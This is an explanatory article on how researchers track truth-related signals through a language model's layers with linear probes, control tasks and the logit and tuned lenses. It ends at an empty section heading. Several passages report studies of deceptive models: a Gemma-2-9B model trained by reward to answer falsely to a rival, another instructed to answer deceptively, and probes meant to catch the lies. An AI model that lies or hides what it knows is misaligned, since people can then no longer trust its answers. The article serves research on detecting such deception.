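# Tracking truth-related representations through the layers of a language model

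## What does it mean to follow truth through a network's layers?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. The model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, then revises that list in a series of steps called layers. The lists contain information about grammar, topic and, for simple factual sentences, whether the sentence is true. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers form visibly separate clusters inside the larger LLaMA-2 models. The clusters are absent in the first layers and appear over the next several, while the direction that separates them changes. Following truth through the layers means taking the same measurement after each layer and comparing the results, which depend heavily on what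 is measured and which kind of truth it concerns.

### From tokens to a prediction

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. "The city of Paris is in France." is eight tokens if each word and the full stop count as one token each. The model then looks up a starting vector for each token, called an embedding. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses sentences of this kind, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, in which each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers.

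Every layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between positions: for each token it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, and brings in a weighted mixture of their contents. The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, associate it with transforming features and retrieving facts. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds something to it, first attention and then the MLP, and the two additions together make one update:

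h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

Here h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, h(0) is the embedding, and f is everything the next layer adds. Each layer has its own f, and the attention part of f also depends on earlier positions. The formula leaves out a rescaling step before each block. The difference between two successive hidden states, called the displacement, is what one layer added. The last hidden state of a 32-layer model is the embedding plus 32 displacements.

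In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel between layers. Information that one layer adds stays unless a later layer removes it. They saw hints that some components do this by adding the negative of what an earlier layer wrote. So a truth signal at layer 12 may survive to the end, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

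The output layer, also called the unembedding, comes after the last layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a single matrix that converts the final hidden state into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

The full stop at the end of the Paris sentence has the same embedding whether the sentence names France or Egypt, so at layer 0 no measurement at that position could distinguish the true version from the false one. Any difference that appears there in later layers must have come through attention from earlier tokens. Attention in these models runs only backwards, so only the last position has access to the entire input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains. Most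 truth studies take their measurements at that position.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticize measuring at the full stop. "The city of Riga is in Latvia." has no truth value until the word "Latvia", so measuring at the full stop assumes that the signal carries over from that word. Marks and Tegmark have some evidence that it does. They swapped hidden states between a run on a true sentence and a run on a false one. In LLaMA-2-13B, the swaps that changed the model's verdict were at the city's name, the end of the sentence including its full stop, and the final token of the prompt, where the model gives its verdict. In the 70B model, the full stop had this role for sentences about cities but not for those about Spanish translations.

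The output layer predicts the text that follows the full stop, and this prediction need not indicate whether the sentence about Paris is true. To get a judgment, a researcher has to prompt the model for one, for instance by putting the sentence between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:", as Poulis and colleagues did in some of their runs.

One pass over the eight tokens produces about a million numbers in the hidden states alone. A researcher can take the vector at any one position and layer and compute a score from it, send it directly to the output layer, skipping the remaining layers, replace it to see whether the output changes, or compare it with the vector one layer below.

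### Three things that go by the name of truth

Statement truth is whether the sentence a researcher gives the model is true. Answer correctness is whether the model's own output is right, such as "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. A third property is the model's tendency to output "True" (or "Yes") rather than "False", which researchers can measure as the difference between the two logits. Marks and Tegmark study only statement truth. They exclude question answering and cases where the model follows an instruction to give an incorrect answer, for example by outputting "Paris is in Egypt".

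Suppose a researcher shows a model a sentence about Paris and asks for "True" or "False". There are four possible cases.

| Sentence | Statement truth | Model's output | Answer correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | true | "True" | correct |
| The city of Paris is in France. | true | "False" | wrong |
| The city of Paris is in Egypt. | false | "True" | wrong |
| The city of Paris is in Egypt. | false | "False" | correct |

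In the third row, the model's output shares only the word "True" with a true statement. Real data sets often lack some of the rows, which makes labels coincide. If the model gets every sentence right, only the first and last rows occur, and statement truth always matches the model's output. If the model outputs "True" every time, statement truth always matches answer correctness. Such data gives a classifier no basis for learning one of the matching labels rather than the other.

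An apparent truth signal could also reflect how likely a sentence is as text. In LLaMA-2-70B, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of .85 between the truth of plain statements about cities and the log probability the model assigns them. For negated statements the correlation was −.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country. Negated sentences are therefore an easy way to check that a truth signal reflects more than familiar wording.

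Moreover, the labels reflect human knowledge, which the model may lack. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which a person can check on a map and label false, even if the model's training data contained nothing about Bissau. They argue for a third label, "neither", for statements on which the model has no adequate support either way. A two-way classifier has to label those statements true or false.

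### Probes, directions and AUROC

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts a truth label from hidden states. A linear probe multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state by a learned weight and adds the results into one score. The weights form a vector in the same space as the hidden states, called the truth direction at that layer. Poulis and colleagues train a separate probe at every layer, so one model yields 32 truth directions, which may differ.

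The usual measure of a probe's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three false ones 0.9, −0.5 and −1.2. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine true–false pairs (the exception is 0.3 against 0.9), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

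Adding 5 to all six scores leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but it puts every score above zero, so a rule that calls positive scores "true" drops from five right out of six to three. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports a similar shift in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The model was given 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid and half made invalid by one change of meaning, and asked whether each followed from its premises. It output YES every time, for an accuracy of 50%. Yet the difference between its YES and NO logits ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, and a linear probe on the hidden states reached 0.964. Most of what looked like hidden knowledge was already in the output logits, but the cut-off was in the wrong place. Moving it to a value fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy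 to 81%.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) shows a milder shift of the same sort. A probe trained on plain text still ranked true statements above false ones in chat format (0.92 in one model and 0.99 in another), but its scores shifted overall. The paper therefore reports gaps between groups of statements instead of raw scores.

An AUROC far below 0.5 is also informative, since reversing the labels turns 0.1 into 0.9. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are always equal, so their labels merge as described above. After reward training, a Gemma-2-9B model answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation, and a probe fitted on ally trials scored 0.006 as a truth detector on rival trials. A probe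 fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the information was still there despite the first probe's near-zero score. The second probe had about twice as many examples, and it may be picking up a retained copy of the input, because the prompt states the bit outright.

### Decodable, predictive and causal evidence

A single-layer probe predicts a truth label from the hidden states of one layer, and if it succeeds, the information is decodable there. Trajectory analysis looks for the same kind of evidence in the whole sequence of hidden states. For example, *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) trains a classifier on the path of every token across all layers. The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate hidden state to show which next token the model would favour if the remaining layers added nothing. The tuned lens first applies a learned correction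 for each layer, which makes the intermediate predictions better calibrated, according to *What do your logits know?* (2026). Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run with the value from another run and measures the change in output. It is the only one of these five methods that tests for a causal effect.

Barez and colleagues argue that a good probe supports the claim that a layer encodes a property, but not that the model uses it. A weak probe also does not prove that the property is absent. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), on trials where the model's output was wrong, a probe on the final layer picked the correct value from about fifty candidates 74% of the time. The correct value was still present at that layer but had not determined the answer.

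Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a truth probe detects and what the model uses, in a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to answer deceptively. They broke the layer-20 hidden state into 16,384 component features and ranked them in two ways, by how closely each lined up with the probe and by how strongly the model's True/False output depended on it. Twelve features appeared in the top hundred of both rankings. Removing shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the outputs, depending on how many they removed. Removing the same number of features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. So the probe picked up some features the model uses, along with many it hardly uses. In a sample of 90 flips, 86 went from "True" to "False" whatever the facts were, so the intervention pushed the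 model toward answering "False" and did not make its answers more correct.

A state can also affect a model's answer when a probe can barely decode the relevant information from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in the middle layers of image models that count objects, where replacing certain states changed the answer although a probe could barely recover the count from them. In the final layer, the count was easy to decode from the same positions, but replacing the states there had no effect. I don't expect exactly the same pattern for factual sentences, but these results rule out using probe accuracy as a measure of causal importance.

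### What "true at layer 12" stands for

The claim that a model judges a sentence true at layer 12 means roughly that a probe gave the model's hidden state at that layer a score above a chosen threshold. The verdict comes from the probe, not from any component of the network. It can change with the threshold, the labelled statements used to train the probe, the prompt format, and the token whose hidden state is scored. The full claim also includes the probe's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks other true statements above false ones.

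The choice of training statements matters most in the early layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on plain city sentences separates true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 on. Between layers 4 and 10, however, the same probe has an AUROC near 0 on negated sentences, meaning it scores nearly all the false ones above the true ones. At layer 7, the probe seems to track whether Paris and France belong together more than whether the sentence is true. A probe trained on plain sentences also works on negated ones only in the middle layers. The prompt matters too. For simple factual sentences, the direction they found without a question was nearly at right angles to the one they found after asking whether the statement was correct.

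A score near the middle is even harder to interpret. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note that 0.5 could mean either that the model's knowledge doesn't settle whether the statement is true or that the probe is poor at distinguishing such statements, and that we can't tell which from an uncalibrated score.

The relative depth of layer 12 depends on the model. It is 0.375 of the way up Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and 0.29 of the way up Gemma-2-9B, which has 42.

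## What does a truth probe at one layer measure?

A truth probe measures how well a simple function of one hidden state reproduces the labels people gave to a set of statements. The probe's AUROC therefore depends on the model, the researcher's choice of statements, and the method used to fit the function.

### From labelled statements to held-out scores

Marks and Tegmark took cities of more than 500,000 people and wrote one true and one false sentence about which country each city is in. They sampled the countries for the false sentences in proportion to how often each country appears in the true ones. If they had sampled the countries evenly, most sentences ending in "China" would be true, and a probe could do well by recognizing only the country.

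Next, the researcher runs every sentence through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and saves the hidden state at one layer and one token. For Llama-3.1-8B, a thousand sentences give a table with 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns, plus a column of labels. The researcher fits a classifier to most of the rows and computes its accuracy or AUROC on the rest.

Only results on held-out examples count as evidence, because hidden states usually have more dimensions than the data set has sentences. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) trained each probe on about 280 examples. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can perfectly separate 280 points even if they are labelled at random, provided the points are in general position. On held-out examples, Aiersilan's linear probes reached AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000 across three models and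 four data sets. Small neural networks trained on the same hidden states scored within 0.01 of them. The benchmarks supplied both the right and the wrong answers, so these figures measure how well the probes detect whether a given text is true, not whether the model's own answers are correct.

With a random split, test sentences share a template and a topic with training sentences, so holding out a whole topic is a harder test of the probe.

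### Three formulas for a truth direction

The simplest truth direction runs from the average false hidden state to the average true one:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the mean hidden states of the true and false training statements. A new hidden state x gets the score θ·x. Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe, and it requires no optimization.

Logistic regression instead searches for the weights w and offset b that make the labels most probable:

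p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Training the probe minimizes −Σ [y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))], where y is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. Most researchers add a penalty on large weights, which matters when there are more weights than examples.

The covariance-corrected direction goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1936:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

In this formula, Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states around their own class mean. It records how much each coordinate varies among statements with the same label, and which coordinates vary together.

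Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates. The mean for true statements exceeds the mean for false ones by (2, 0). Within each class, each coordinate has variance 1 and the coordinates have a correlation of 0.8. The mean direction uses only the first coordinate, so true statements score 2 higher on average than false ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. If the data are normally distributed, a random true statement scores higher than a random false one with probability Φ(2/√2) = 0.921, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

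The corrected direction is proportional to (1, −0.8). The second coordinate by itself contains no information about truth, but it shares most of its variation with the first, so subtracting it cancels some of the first coordinate's noise. The gap between the means is still 2, while the standard deviation falls to √(1 − 1.28 + 0.64) = 0.6. The AUROC rises to Φ(2/(0.6√2)) = 0.991.

Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds this same corrected direction when given unlimited normally distributed data with equal covariances. But if the correlation were −0.8 in a new set of statements, the corrected direction would score only 0.796, while the mean direction would still score 0.921. Marks and Tegmark therefore apply the correction only when the test statements come from the same distribution as the training statements.

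The direction that classifies best may also have little effect on the model. Marks and Tegmark trained mean and logistic regression probes on city sentences, and both kinds classified Spanish translations of the sentences about equally well. They also added each probe's direction to the hidden states of the false translations in LLaMA-2-13B. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model confidently treats false statements as true, the mean direction scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction scored 0.13.

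### Where the method came from

Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) set the pattern for supervised truth probes. According to Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the study used 6,084 statements on six topics and hidden states from Meta's OPT-6.7B. The classifier, a small neural network with three hidden layers, was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth.

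Burns and colleagues had proposed a method without labels in 2022, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It takes pairs made of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains a probe p to minimize the average of

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term of the CCS loss is small when the two probabilities in a pair add up to 1. The second term penalizes giving 0.5 to everything, which adds 0.25 per pair to the loss, compared with 0.0001 for outputs of 0.99 and 0.01. CCS often exceeded 80% accuracy, but on GPT-J, the only model in the study with the now standard decoder-only design, its accuracy was 62.1%.

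A probe can get a loss of zero under the formula without tracking truth, by outputting 1 for every sentence without "not" and 0 for every sentence with it. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by normalizing the two groups of sentences separately. Levinstein and Herrmann did the same with LLaMA-30B, but their probes still learned to separate plain sentences from negated ones. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for plain sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, and accuracy was 55%. Partly in response to such failures, Marks and Tegmark built data sets of simple, unambiguous sentences and included negated versions of several sets.

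### Choosing the layer

A user must choose a layer before seeing the data the probe will run on. The layer that turns out to work best on those data is called the oracle layer, and its results are optimistic. Aiersilan's AUROCs are optimistic in this way because they come from whichever layer scored highest.

Probing at a fixed depth, often the middle, takes the least compute. *PARALLAX* (2026) uses four fixed depths between 0.60 and 0.85 of the network. But a fixed depth can miss the best layer, which varies between models. In Aiersilan's results on the three natural-language data sets, probes performed best at layers 13 to 18 of 32 in Llama and Mistral models, close to the middle, but at layers 19 to 25 of 28 in a Qwen model.

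Marks and Tegmark used patching to choose which layer to probe. They found the layers where swapping the hidden state over the closing punctuation changed the model's true-or-false verdict, and probed the last of these, layer 15 in LLaMA-2-13B. This method selects a layer whose hidden state affects the verdict, but it requires a separate run for every layer and token, and a prompt that asks for a verdict.

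Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, computed the ratio of between-class to within-class variance at each layer and chose the layer where it was highest. For Llama-3.1-8B, this was layer 12, counting from zero. For the older Llama-2-7B, the ratio had a clear peak only on Spanish translations, so the rule gave little guidance elsewhere. The ratio can also miss useful structure. In the example above, the ratio summed over both coordinates is 0.5 whatever the correlation, but the best possible AUROC is 0.921 without the correlation and 0.991 with it.

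Cross-validation measures probe performance directly. The researcher splits the training data into, say, five parts. At each layer, they train a probe on four parts, test it on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. They then rank the layers by average score, as *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) does. This needs no evaluation data, only a few more probe fits per layer.

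In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison of rules for choosing a layer. They had five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters answer questions from five data sets, and labelled each answer right or wrong by exact match or, if that failed, by another language model's judgement. For each data set, they trained a probe (a small neural network) at every layer to predict whether an answer was correct, using 9,000 answers for training, 1,000 for validation and at least 7,400 more for testing. Each rule then picked a layer, and its score was the test AUROC of the probe at that layer.

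Several of the rules use only the shape of the cloud of hidden states. RankMe estimates how many directions the cloud fills. Curvature is the average angle by which the path turns from token to token. Intrinsic dimension is roughly how many numbers are needed to describe a point in the cloud, estimated from each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. Wang and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension often peaks in the middle layers and then reaches a higher peak near the output. They attribute the later peak to surface wording and propose using the layer at the first peak, skipping any peak that is followed by further increases over the next few layers. They call this rule FEPoID, for first effective peak of intrinsic dimension.

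The table gives average AUROCs over the five question sets for three of the models, with probes on the last generated token.

| Layer picked | Needs labels | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First effective peak of intrinsic dimension | no | 0.7253 | 0.8531 | 0.7061 |
| Lowest validation loss | yes | 0.7250 | 0.8457 | 0.7105 |
| Lowest curvature | no | 0.6970 | 0.8472 | 0.7022 |
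| Highest intrinsic dimension | no | 0.6843 | 0.8071 | 0.6476 |
| Highest RankMe | no | 0.6860 | 0.7394 | 0.6102 |
| Largest relative gradient | yes | 0.6879 | 0.7713 | 0.6339 |
| Highest gradient signal-to-noise | yes | 0.6028 | 0.7436 | 0.6361 |

Wang and colleagues present FEPoID as the best rule, but on questions it practically ties with validation loss. Its largest lead across the five models is 0.007, and it trails by 0.004 on the smallest. Its advantage is clearer on summaries, where it scores 0.608 to validation loss's 0.591 for the Llama model and 0.771 to 0.712 for Mistral. FEPoID doesn't use labels, but the probe needs them anyway, so the rule saves only about 20 seconds of computing over all 32 layers.

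The choice of token mattered more than the choice between these two rules. The Llama model often kept writing after it had answered, repeating itself or going off topic. When Wang and colleagues moved the probe to the end of the first sentence, FEPoID's average rose from 0.725 to 0.875 for Llama. For Mistral, which usually stops after one sentence, it rose only from 0.853 to 0.869.

The effect of a small error in choosing the layer varies a lot. With logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B, all the layers within three of the chosen one scored between 0.847 and 0.856 on TriviaQA. On PsiLoQA, the AUROC fell from 0.885 at the chosen layer to 0.792 one layer later, then rose to 0.856 at the next. I think jumps like that reflect instability in the fitted probes more than a loss of the signal at one layer, which is a reason to distrust any claim based on a single peak.

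### What a high score leaves open

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that separated truths from lies with 94% accuracy at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, and concludes that the model determines the truth of a statement in its early to middle layers. The accuracy alone doesn't support that conclusion, because the classifier might track something that only correlates with truth, or something the model never uses.

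Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on three late layers of LLaMA-30B, where it labelled 81% to 83% of scientific facts correctly. On negated versions of such facts, its accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. They then added the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts was still only 53% to 60%, even though the classifier had trained on the un-negated version of every test sentence.

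More varied training data might repair this particular failure. Their deeper objection is that researchers can only train on sentences they can label with confidence, which excludes disputed claims such as "a higher minimum wage raises unemployment." Among the remaining sentences, truth nearly coincides with being commonly believed, being easy to verify online, or appearing in textbooks. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would get the same high score as a probe for truth. Researchers can rule out some of these alternatives with better data, but to rule out all of them they would need reliable labels for the sentences they had to exclude.

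Training the probe without labels doesn't help. For any property P, the probabilities that a statement is true and has P, and that it is false or lacks P, sum to 1. A probe for "true and commonly believed" therefore satisfies the consistency condition in Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) just as well as a probe for truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions for a pattern to represent truth: it has information about truth, the model uses it, and it can be wrong. A probe's accuracy on held-out data is evidence only for the first. To illustrate the second, they describe someone whose uncle is always wrong about stock prices. That person can forecast well by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or trade on them. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate labels from hidden states without matching anything the model acts on.

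Marks and Tegmark answer part of the objection. They trained probes on text whose last token was either very likely or unlikely, regardless of truth. These probes did worse than chance on data where likely sentences tend to be false, so probes trained on true and false statements must pick up more than plausibility. But Marks and Tegmark concede that they can't use their simple statements to separate truth from common belief or verifiability.

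Bao and colleagues attribute probes' failure on negated statements to the model rather than the probe. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Beating chance is a weak test, but the trend suggests that stronger models represent plain and negated statements more alike. Probes on early layers can also get true and false backwards on negated sentences, even in a model where probes on later layers do not. These results don't answer the deeper objection that a probe may track what is commonly believed rather than what is true, because a negated sentence can also be commonly believed.

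Herrmann and Levinstein turned their criticism into a set of requirements in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested linear probes against four of these: accuracy, use by the model, coherence across related statements, and uniformity across subjects. Probes did well on accuracy in large models, and shifting hidden states along the probe's direction reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence was only moderate, and uniformity depended on diverse training data.

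### Control tasks

A probe may also score well because it learned the task itself, rather than because the layer represents the property being probed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed this problem for probes that predict a word's part of speech. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by memorizing which word got which label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

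A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Using selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. In ELMo, the language model used in the study, the first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the identity of each word is easier to read from the first layer.

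This control works because the same words recur in the test data. Whole statements usually don't recur, so a probe trained on random labels for statements would score about 50% on held-out data, however powerful it was. A more informative control for city sentences would give each country a random label, which a probe could learn by recognizing countries. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same idea to probes that predict whether a hidden state leads to success. Success rates differ between positions, so a probe could score well by recognizing the position alone. Shuffling the labels within each position leaves position as the only useful clue. Probes trained on the real labels beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model.

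Another control keeps the labels but replaces the model's trained weights with random ones. When Bao and colleagues did this to Llama-3.1-8B, four kinds of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the trained weights. The probes therefore could not have learned to tell true statements from false ones using the raw input alone.

Some papers criticize control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the ideal model for Hewitt and Liang's control task is a pure memorizer, so the task is quite unlike a real language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy drops substantially when the language model has random weights, so this accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe.

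High selectivity does not establish that a probe measures truth, because a probe for "commonly believed" would also beat a random-label control by a wide margin. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore goes too far, in the case of truth, when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the target property. *PARALLAX* gives an example from MedHallu, a medical benchmark whose answer pairs GPT-4 wrote with access to the reference answer. A direction fitted to those pairs tracks agreement with the reference text instead of hallucination, and a random-label control would not reveal this.

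### The case for a third class

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested their proposed third label, "neither", on statements about which a model has no knowledge. They invented names to make sentences such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Across 16 models, ordinary two-way probes often confidently classified these sentences as true or false, even though the researchers had added a procedure that let the probes abstain.

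sAwMIL, an alternative to two-way probes, trains three linear probes, one each to separate true, false, and neither-true-nor-false statements from the rest. It then converts their scores into probabilities that sum to 1. It also examines every token, not just the last, and learns which ones matter. It outperformed the two-way probes and generalized better to new subjects. However, a plain three-way classifier on the last token did about as well on familiar subjects, so much of the gain there seems to come from adding the third class.

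Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the "true" and "false" directions are not opposites, and infer that models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically. They trained each probe to separate one group from the rest, which could produce this result by itself. Suppose the true statements are at (1, 0), the false ones at (−1, 0) and the invented ones, which are neither, at (0, 3). True and false are then exact opposites along one axis. But the direction from the mean of the rest to the true group is (1.5, −1.5), and the corresponding direction for the false group is (−1.5, −1.5). These are at right angles because the invented statements lie off to one side and tilt both directions.

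Levinstein and Herrmann's objection also applies to the invented names. A probe could identify the third class by detecting unfamiliar strings such as "Staakess", rather than the model's lack of knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their synthetic statements need further validation. Real but obscure facts, such as where Bissau is, would be a better test if the model had never learned them. A researcher would first have to establish what the model doesn't know.

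## What do the logit lens and the tuned lens read at each layer?

A lens decodes the hidden state after each layer with the model's own output layer, so unlike a truth probe, it needs no statements labelled true or false. The decoded states show how the next-token prediction develops across layers. If the prompt asks whether a statement is true, a researcher can compare the probabilities of "True" and "False" at each layer to get a truth reading.

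### The logit lens

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020), using the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 numbers. For one layer and one token position, the logit lens takes four steps:

1. Save the hidden state h(l) after layer l.
2. Apply the normalisation that the model normally applies after its last layer. In Llama models, this divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant.
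3. Multiply the result by the output matrix, W_U, which gives one logit per token.
4. Turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function.

As a formula:

LogitLens(h(l)) = softmax(W_U · Norm(h(l)))

*LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) applies the logit lens formula to Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5. The formula gives the model's actual output at the last layer, but at any earlier layer it leaves out all the changes that later layers make to the hidden state.

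In GPT-2, decoding the earliest layers often gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of roughly the right kind, and the last ones refined the guess. After "model with 175", the top guess was "million" in earlier layers and a comma in later ones, although the correct continuation was "billion". The final top guess was usually among the leading candidates by the middle layers.

The logit lens works only if the hidden states at earlier layers use roughly the same coordinates as those at the last layer. A network could rotate its hidden states at every layer without losing any information, and the output matrix would then produce gibberish before the last layer. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why this mostly doesn't happen in GPT-2. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the coordinates the same, and training penalizes large weights, which favours many small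 changes over a few big ones.

The post also gives an example of information the lens can miss. One sentence in the prompt says that people sometimes use the word "plasma" for a state of matter, and the next begins "Other times, when people say". The model correctly predicted "plasma" as the next word, but the lens ranked it low until the last few layers. The model must have kept the word somewhere to copy it, though not in a form the output matrix could decode.

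### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens worked less well on other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that it gave no plausible predictions for much of the network in BLOOM, GPT-Neo and OPT-125M. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just received. An extended version, which runs the last layer on the intermediate hidden state before decoding it, only partly fixed the problem for GPT-Neo.

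The logit lens can also favour some tokens regardless of the input. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probability for each token over a large body of text, did the same for the model's final output, and compared the two averages with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For final probabilities p and lens probabilities q, this is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

where the sum runs over all tokens v. It is zero when the two distributions match. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was 4 to 5 bits, so the lens typically gave tokens 16 to 32 times too little probability, weighting each token by how often the model predicts it. By comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

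The bias could affect "True" and "False" differently, so a lens might favour "True" at layer 10 for every sentence, true or false.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that common tokens rank highest in early layers, and interpreted them as statistical guesses that the model makes before it has processed much context.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. First, the logit lens treats the sum of all later displacements as zero. If that sum is far from zero on average, the final normalisation and output matrix receive a vector unlike any they normally handle. Adding a constant vector b(l) corrects for the average. Second, hidden states at different layers vary along different directions, and the last layer often changes them sharply. A matrix A(l) can translate one layer's coordinates into those the output layer expects. Together these give the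 tuned lens:

TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens(A(l) h(l) + b(l))

The tuned lens gives each layer its own affine map, a matrix A(l) plus a constant vector b(l), while the model's weights stay fixed. The logit lens is the special case where A(l) is the identity matrix and b(l) is zero. Each map is trained to minimize the average of D(p_final ‖ p_lens) over ordinary text. The target is the model's own final prediction, right or wrong, so training uses no truth labels.

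Belrose and colleagues initialized each map to the identity and trained it for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, or about 66 million tokens. For a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, each map has 4,096² + 4,096, or about 16.8 million, parameters. Thirty-two maps have 537 million, around 7% of the model's total. Decoding the output of every component as well requires far more parameters. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026), a full set of such maps is nearly half the size of the model.

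The standard comparison between the lenses uses perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability given to the actual next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among ten tokens. Across the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity varied less between models. It was also much less biased towards particular tokens. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) found similar gains in the middle layers, where decoding accuracy rose from 0.05–0.08 with the logit lens to 0.30–0.36 with a tuned lens.

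A lens could make better predictions while relying on different information from the model, so Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same information. They found the directions in hidden-state space that most affected the tuned lens's output, erased each one by setting it to its average value, and measured how much the model's own output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

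In the second test, they replaced a hidden state's component along the ten most important directions with the component from another text, then checked whether the lens's prediction and the model's output shifted in the same way. The shifts agreed better in later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. Both tests used general text, so they support using the tuned lens to read next-token predictions, but they don't show that it reads truth.

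### From token probabilities to a truth reading

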